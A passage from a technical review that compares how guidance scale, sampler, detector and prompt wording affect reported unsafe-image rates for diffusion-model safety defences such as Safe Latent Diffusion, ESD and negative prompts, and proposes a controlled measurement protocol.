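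Safety guidance that keeps separate conditional, unconditional and safety predictions would need three model runs per step instead of one. *ScaleErasure* (2026) addresses similar overhead in models that build a picture from coarse to fine resolution. Its safety guidance needs two additional runs, one for a safe concept and one for an unsafe concept, but it skips them for the later half of the resolutions, where it finds guidance unnecessary. The guided model is only modestly slower than the unprotected one.

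Developers can also erase concepts from distilled models, but they have to choose a value of g for training. Because guidance inflates the direction d in FLUX.1-dev, Ziv and Sharif trained with a nudity erasure method, EraseAnything, at a guidance value of 1. They then tested the edited models at their usual sampling values (3.5 for FLUX.1-dev). Erasure was consistently weaker than with the method's default training value, and quality was no better. An edit made at one guidance value may therefore not carry over proportionally to another, although the s × η formula requires it to.

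Ziv and Sharif kept the sampling value fixed in that experiment, as they did for the unprotected model. Changing the number of sampling steps made little difference. Q16 flagged 54.6% of pictures for violent prompts with 50 steps and 55.5% with 16. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) compares its method with eight others on FLUX.1-dev, again at 3.5, with 28 steps. These rates can't show whether a user who raises the value to 5 gets more unsafe pictures, even though Ziv and Sharif's measurement of the model's predictions suggests that a higher value pushes more strongly towards whatever the prompt requests.

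## Why studies run at different guidance values disagree

Published rates of unsafe images for the same model can differ by a factor of two, and studies sometimes rank the same two defences in opposite orders. Guidance scale could explain some of these disagreements, because researchers choose different values or don't report one. Whether it explains a particular disagreement depends on how much it can change the rate compared with the sampler, the detector, the prompts and chance.

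### How far each setting can move a rate

The sweep by Pan and colleagues gives the best estimate of the guidance scale's effect on an unprotected model. On I2P, the nudity rate levelled off between 51% and 61% at scales of 3 and above, and the violence rate barely changed. Two studies that run the same unprotected model at ordinary scales such as 5 and 7.5 should therefore differ by at most about ten percentage points for nudity and hardly at all for violence. A larger gap needs another explanation, unless one study ran close to s = 1.

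Changing the sampler can move a rate by about as much. Choi and colleagues ran their nudity tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with both DDPM, which adds fresh noise at every step, and DPM-Solver++, which adds none. Their table includes two defences from other researchers, SAFREE and TraSCE. TraSCE uses gradients to correct the image during sampling.

| Method | P4D, DDPM | P4D, DPM-Solver++ | UnlearnDiffAtk, DDPM | UnlearnDiffAtk, DPM-Solver++ | MMA-Diffusion, DDPM | MMA-Diffusion, DPM-Solver++ |
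|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 85.4% | 96.0% | 65.5% | 69.7% | 94.9% | 97.2% |
| SAFREE | 52.9% | 37.7% | 27.5% | 22.5% | 61.1% | 59.1% |
| TraSCE | 29.1% | 13.9% | 13.4% | 4.2% | 49.0% | 55.4% |
| Static negative prompt | 33.8% | 29.8% | 18.3% | 14.1% | 45.3% | 59.8% |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 2.6% | 2.0% | 5.9% | 4.9% | 16.4% | 9.9% |

When the sampler changed, the P4D rate without protection rose by almost 11 points. The rates with defences changed by up to 15 points, some up and some down. On MMA-Diffusion, the negative prompt did better than SAFREE and TraSCE with DDPM, but slightly worse than both with DPM-Solver++. Changing the sampler can therefore reverse the order of two defences whose rates are within about 15 points of each other.

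Part of this effect may come from differences in how strongly guidance acts. In the earlier example with a single number in place of an image, at the same nominal scale, a deterministic sampler concentrated the results far more than one that adds noise. If images behave similarly, two studies that both report s = 7.5 but use different samplers have not applied equally strong guidance.

In the one direct test of the number of steps, by Ziv and Sharif, an unprotected FLUX.1-dev produced violent images at almost the same rate with 16 steps as with 50. The number of steps matters more for defences that start at a fixed step, as most of Safe Latent Diffusion's presets do.

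Chance also contributes to the disagreement, because the adversarial sets are small. Judging by the percentages they report, Choi and colleagues appear to have used about 95 pictures for each version of Ring-A-Bell and about 150 for P4D. With 95 pictures, a measured rate of 21% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

### I2P under two protocols

Schramowski and colleagues generated ten images per prompt and used Q16 and NudeNet together. They report the model and a deterministic sampler (linear multistep), but not the guidance scale. They probably used the scale that I2P records for each prompt. If so, the published rates average over the scales that users had chosen.

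Gandikota and colleagues used the same prompts and recorded seeds but generated one image per prompt, all at s = 7.5. They used only NudeNet and counted nine classes of exposed body parts, a much wider definition than that of Schramowski and colleagues, who counted exposed genitalia. They mainly report the percentage change from Stable Diffusion 1.4, which produced 796 images with exposed body parts, or 17% of the total. Their ESD model, with "nudity" erased at η = 1, produced 134.

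The two protocols lead to different conclusions about Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered images. Schramowski and colleagues found an overall unsafe rate of 40%, against 39% for version 1.4, which suggests that filtering did not help. Gandikota and colleagues' results suggest that it partly worked, since they counted 417 images with exposed body parts, a fall of almost half.

The first figure covers seven categories of harm, most of which the filter did not target, and it includes Q16's false alarms. This is enough to explain the gap without the guidance scale. When Schramowski and colleagues counted only nudity in their test with country names, they also found a large drop.

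Gandikota and colleagues compared ESD with Safe Latent Diffusion in two ways and got opposite results. ESD at η = 10 removed more exposed body parts than Safe Latent Diffusion's Max preset in every class. With the combined detector, Max had the lower rate in all seven I2P categories, for example 14% against 26% for violence and 6% against 8% for sexual content. Most of this disagreement is probably because the ESD model had learned to avoid only "nudity", while Safe Latent Diffusion's safety concept also covers other kinds of harm.

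The second comparison may also mix protocols. All 21 figures in the columns for the unprotected model, Medium and Max match those that Schramowski and colleagues had published. Rates from one image per prompt would vary by a point or two, so an independent run of that kind would be unlikely to match them all. Gandikota and colleagues probably copied these columns. If they measured ESD's columns at s = 7.5 with one image per prompt, the table compares rates at a fixed scale with rates at the recorded scales.

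### What a single scale does to I2P

Replacing the recorded scales with one value changes the unsafe share of individual prompts much more than the average. For example, if a prompt has an unsafe share of 6% at s = 1 and the baseline is 5%, the odds formula gives a share of 12% at s = 5, 18% at s = 7.5 and 27% at s = 10. A set of such prompts, half with a recorded scale of 5 and half with 10, would average 19%, compared with 18% at a fixed 7.5. The shares of prompts below the baseline change in the opposite direction, which hides more of the change. A study that reports only the average could therefore miss large shifts in which prompts are dangerous.

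A fixed scale also makes it possible to compare prompts, because a difference between two of them can no longer come from the scales their users picked. But it makes the test differ more from how I2P's creators found the prompts, which was by searching for images. If the recorded seed and scale produced the image that the search returned, rerunning the prompt with them comes close to reproducing an image already selected for being unsafe. The same seed at 7.5 produces a related image that was not selected this way, so the rate should drop slightly, whether the recorded scale was above or below 7.5. This selection could have affected only one of the ten images per prompt in the 2023 study, but it could affect every image in a run that generates one image per prompt with the recorded settings.

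For protected models, fixing the guidance scale s also fixes the strength of any safety term that s multiplies. Schramowski and colleagues describe scales of up to 20 as typical, so in a study that used recorded scales, the strength of that term could have varied widely among the images counted in a single reported rate.

There is some evidence that the two studies used similar scales in their quality tests on ordinary captions, because the unprotected model's FID depends on guidance and was nearly the same in both. Gandikota and colleagues measured 14.50 at s = 7.5, and Schramowski and colleagues measured 14.43. The scales could still have differed if other differences between the studies cancelled out the effect on FID.

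Even so, the two groups got different results for Safe Latent Diffusion. When Gandikota and colleagues ran it, FID was 18.7 for Medium and 25.3 for Max, compared with the published 16.9 and 18.8. They reported the published figures in their main table and their own in a footnote. The baselines were nearly equal, so the guidance scale is unlikely to be the cause. In at least some experiments, they replaced the 20-term safety concept with the concept they wanted to erase, which could have changed how much the method altered harmless images.

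### Safe Latent Diffusion against a negative prompt

In 2023, Safe Latent Diffusion's Max preset had an unsafe rate of 9% on I2P, compared with 18% for a negative prompt. In 2026, Choi and colleagues found that the negative prompt had a much lower unsafe rate than the Max preset on adversarial prompts. In 2025, Li and colleagues did not test a negative prompt, but they found that Safe Latent Diffusion's weakest preset produced more nudity than no protection.

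| | Schramowski and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance scale | Not in the protocol, probably each prompt's recorded value | 7.5, given as the default | Not stated |
| Prompts | I2P | I2P sexual prompts, Ring-A-Bell, MMA-Diffusion | Ring-A-Bell, P4D, UnlearnDiffAtk, MMA-Diffusion |
| Sampler | Linear multistep | Not named, 50 steps | DDPM, 50 steps |
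| Detector | Q16 or NudeNet, share of images flagged | NudeNet, number of exposed body parts in five classes | NudeNet, share of images scoring above 0.6 |
| Text of the negative prompt | The 20-term safety concept | None tested | Seven terms for nudity |
| Negative-prompt formula | Standard | None tested | Defined with a separate weight, probably run in the standard form |

The full results from Choi and colleagues show that the reversal holds on every set of attacks.

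| Method | Ring-A-Bell (first version) | P4D | UnlearnDiffAtk | MMA-Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 92.6% | 85.4% | 65.5% | 94.9% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Medium | 95.6% | 90.7% | 68.3% | 94.5% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Strong | 92.6% | 91.4% | 58.5% | 91.3% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, Max | 78.9% | 78.8% | 50.7% | 88.5% |
| Static negative prompt | 21.1% | 33.8% | 18.3% | 45.3% |

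The negative prompt leads Max by 32 to 58 points, far more than a change of sampler or chance variation in small sets could produce.

The guidance scale is also an unlikely cause, because the odds formula gives the same order at every scale. Suppose that both methods use the same text and that Safe Latent Diffusion's mask is fully on, as it nearly is in Max. Dividing the unsafe odds under Safe Latent Diffusion by those under a standard negative prompt cancels every term that contains s:

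ratio of unsafe odds = baseline odds / concept odds

With a 5% baseline and a text that gives unsafe pictures 90% of the time, Safe Latent Diffusion's odds of an unsafe picture are about 170 times lower at any guidance scale, and momentum widens the gap. Real models will show a smaller difference, but changing s alone should not reverse it. A negative prompt with its own weight λ could outperform Max, but only if λ exceeds s, or 2s when momentum is at its limit. Choi and colleagues don't state their λ, so they may have used a very strong negative prompt, although their running times suggest they used the standard formula.

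Adversarial prompts may also explain some of the disagreement, since the 2023 test used prompts from ordinary users. They can't be the whole explanation, because Yu and Moon tested both defences on two of the attacks that Choi and colleagues used, MMA-Diffusion and UnlearnDiffAtk, and found that Max beat the negative prompt. Yu and Moon averaged four detectors where Choi and colleagues used one, but the change of detector would have to strongly favour one defence to explain a 43-point lead on MMA-Diffusion.

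The most plausible cause is the wording of the negative prompt and the safety concept. In the 2023 study, both used the same 20 terms. In the 2026 study, the negative prompt was seven terms about nudity. Choi and colleagues appear to have run the other defences with their original wording, since they tested SAFREE and TraSCE with the new terms in a separate experiment. If Safe Latent Diffusion also kept its original list, only a few of its 20 terms concerned nudity, and the others pulled its safety prediction towards theft, weapons and vandalism.

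The odds formula shows how much the choice of text could matter. Suppose a prompt is unsafe 80% of the time at s = 1, the baseline is 5%, and s = 7.5. If both methods use a text that gives nudity 90% of the time, the negative prompt leaves 2% of pictures unsafe and Max leaves almost none. If Max instead uses a mixed list that gives nudity only 20% of the time, almost every picture is unsafe under Max, even with full momentum. The 20% is an assumption, but one run of the mixed list as an ordinary prompt would measure it.

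In the experiment with SAFREE and TraSCE, the new terms lowered the unsafe rate by 1 to 11 points, much less than the gap between the studies. But both methods' original terms were already about sex and nudity, which left less room for improvement. Running Safe Latent Diffusion with the seven terms and the negative prompt with the 20 would test directly whether the terms explain the gap.

Results for Safe Latent Diffusion alone also vary between laboratories. *Decoupled Safety Control* reported 48% unsafe pictures on its Ring-A-Bell prompts, while Choi and colleagues found 69% to 80% for the Max preset on three versions of the attack. The two papers' results for Max agree on MMA-Diffusion, at 88% and 88.5%, and on CLIP scores for ordinary captions, at 29.3. Choi and colleagues measured a CLIP score of 30.8 for Medium, so *Decoupled Safety Control* may have used Max rather than the default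 Medium preset, as assumed earlier.

### When a weak preset does no better than none

Li and colleagues ran three presets of Safe Latent Diffusion with the settings from the 2023 paper. They generated four images per prompt and counted NudeNet's detections of exposed body parts.

| Prompts | No protection | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P, sexual | 1,070 | 856 | 660 | 207 |
| Ring-A-Bell | 3,279 | 3,523 | 3,512 | 1,864 |
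| MMA-Diffusion | 2,732 | 2,775 | 2,690 | 1,409 |

The presets rank in the expected order on ordinary users' prompts, but on the adversarial prompts Weak and Medium have about as many detections as no protection. The model, code and detector were the same across the rows, so the prompts caused the difference. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison between papers.

The 7% rise in detections on Ring-A-Bell does not necessarily mean that more pictures were unsafe, because unprotected pictures there averaged almost two detections each. The whole increase came from female breasts and genitalia, while detections of buttocks and male genitalia fell slightly. Since most of the pictures already contained nudity, small changes in pose or framing could have produced the increase.

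The two weaker presets, Weak and Medium, probably fail because their safety guidance starts too late. Li and colleagues observed that some prompts trigger unsafe images that the model has memorised, and that these images settle within the first few steps, often fewer than five. Guidance that starts after that can change little. The sign problem in the mask could make the failure worse. A higher guidance scale would strengthen the safety term in the later steps, but it would also strengthen the adversarial prompt in the earlier, unprotected steps.

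The measured benefit of the Strong preset depends heavily on the counting method. In one study, the preset removed 43% of the detections on Ring-A-Bell and 48% on MMA-Diffusion, but Choi and colleagues found almost no benefit on either attack. The first study counts a drop from two exposed body parts to one in a picture as a halving, while Choi and colleagues count it as no change.

Even the results without protection disagree. Li and colleagues reported 2,732 detections in 4,000 MMA-Diffusion images, so at most 68% of the images contained one, while Choi and colleagues counted 95% as unsafe. Both used NudeNet with a threshold of 0.6. However, Li and colleagues used a detector that locates individual body parts and kept five classes, while Choi and colleagues describe a classifier that gives the whole image one score, so the two thresholds are not equivalent. The guidance scale could hardly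 explain the gap, since the nudity rate changes so little at ordinary scales.

### Models compared at their default settings

Studies that compare several models usually run each one at its default guidance scale. This is the right choice for finding out what users are likely to encounter, but it doesn't show which model is most prone to producing unsafe images, because the scale changes along with the model.

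On MMA-Diffusion, Choi and colleagues measured unsafe rates without protection of 95% for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 44% for XL. The default guidance scale is 7.5 for 1.4 and 5.0 for XL, so if they used the defaults, XL had both the lower scale and the lower rate. But the sweep by Pan and colleagues suggests that a change of that size in the scale changes the unsafe rate by about ten points, so other causes would have to explain the remaining 40 or so. One is the attack, which its makers developed against older models. Its odd wording may lose its effect on a model with different text encoders.

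Using the same guidance value doesn't make results from different models comparable, because models have no common unit of guidance. Ziv and Sharif ran both Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and FLUX.1-dev at 3.5, but for FLUX.1-dev this is the embedded guidance value, not the ordinary scale. The models' nudity rates of 24% and 26% are close at this setting but could diverge at 2 or 5. Even when two models use the ordinary formula, the size of the difference between the conditional and unconditional predictions depends on training, so the same scale changes their predictions by different amounts.

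Recent work on newer models differs in other ways. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026) tested five open models with their external safety filters switched off, including FLUX.1-dev and models that hobbyists had trained further on explicit material. People rated 1,500 of the images.

| Type of prompt | Images that people judged harmful |
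|---|---|
| Gore | 89.2% |
| Sexual content | 47.6% |
| Hate speech | 46.0% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 43.6% |
| Self-harm | 34.5% |

These rates pool models whose guidance values measure different things, so they can't be placed on a curve of unsafe rate against s. The hobbyist versions were especially prone to produce sexual images, and extra training on explicit pictures probably makes nudity more common with an empty prompt as well as with explicit prompts. Guidance depends on the difference between the model's predictions with the prompt and with an empty one, so the same s may act quite differently on a hobbyist version and on the model it came from.

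The study also found that automated moderation tools flagged few harmless images but missed many harmful ones, and could not effectively identify stereotypes or hate speech. Human judgment would therefore tend to give a higher rate than these tools for the same images. Comparing the 2026 rates with automated rates from 2023 could suggest a worsening trend that is partly due to the switch from automated tools to human judgment.

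Plotting each model's unsafe rate over a range of guidance scales would avoid having to choose between comparing models at their default scales and comparing them at the same scale. The ranking of two models depends on the scale only if their curves cross. Plotting the rate against prompt adherence instead of guidance scale would also help, because it compares models at settings where they follow prompts about equally well, although the CLIP score may be too coarse a measure of adherence for this.

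### A comparison that isolates guidance

To measure the effect of the guidance scale, researchers need to change it while keeping the model, prompts, seeds, image size, sampler, steps and detector the same. Reusing the seeds lets them compare pictures that started from the same noise at different scales, so differences between easy and hard prompts cancel. They can also count how many pictures turned from safe to unsafe and how many went the other way, since the average could stay the same even if hundreds changed in each direction.

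The prompts should include explicit requests, innocently worded prompts that sometimes produce unsafe images, and ordinary captions. The baseline images come from an empty prompt, which makes the conditional and unconditional predictions identical. The guidance scale then has no effect, so the baseline needs only one run.

Detectors need separate checks at each guidance scale because strong guidance changes how pictures look. People should label a random sample of both flagged and unflagged pictures. Checking only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but not the harmful pictures the detectors missed, which were the larger problem in the 2026 ratings.

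For protected models, the strength of the safety term is the hardest thing to hold constant, because in most formulas it depends on the guidance scale s. The table gives the weight against the unwanted concept under four arrangements, leaving out momentum.

| Guidance scale s | Standard negative prompt | Negative prompt with separate weight λ = 6.5 | Safe Latent Diffusion, mask fully on | The same, with the safety term multiplied by 7.5 / s |
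|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 6.5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 7.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 15 | 14 | 6.5 | 15 | 7.5 |

The second and fourth arrangements show what stronger guidance towards the user's prompt does when the protection stays the same. The first and third show what happens when a user changes the guidance scale in existing software, where the protection changes too. Both questions are useful, but a paper that reports only one result should state which question it answers. Safe Latent Diffusion's capped safety scale can't keep the push constant, so researchers would have to add the factor of 7.5 / s to the code.

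A study also needs enough images to detect a change in the harmful-image rate. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% four times out of five takes about 1,100 independent images at each guidance scale. With 95 prompts and one image each, which appears to be the size of one Ring-A-Bell version, a study could detect a rise from 20% that reliably only if the rate reached about 38%. Several images from one prompt give less information than the same number from different prompts, so adding prompts is better than adding seeds.

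Sweeping the guidance scale takes little compute. With 1,000 prompts, five seeds and five scales, a sweep needs 25,000 images, which would take about 22 hours on one graphics card at the 3.2 seconds per image that Choi and colleagues measured for Stable Diffusion 1.4.
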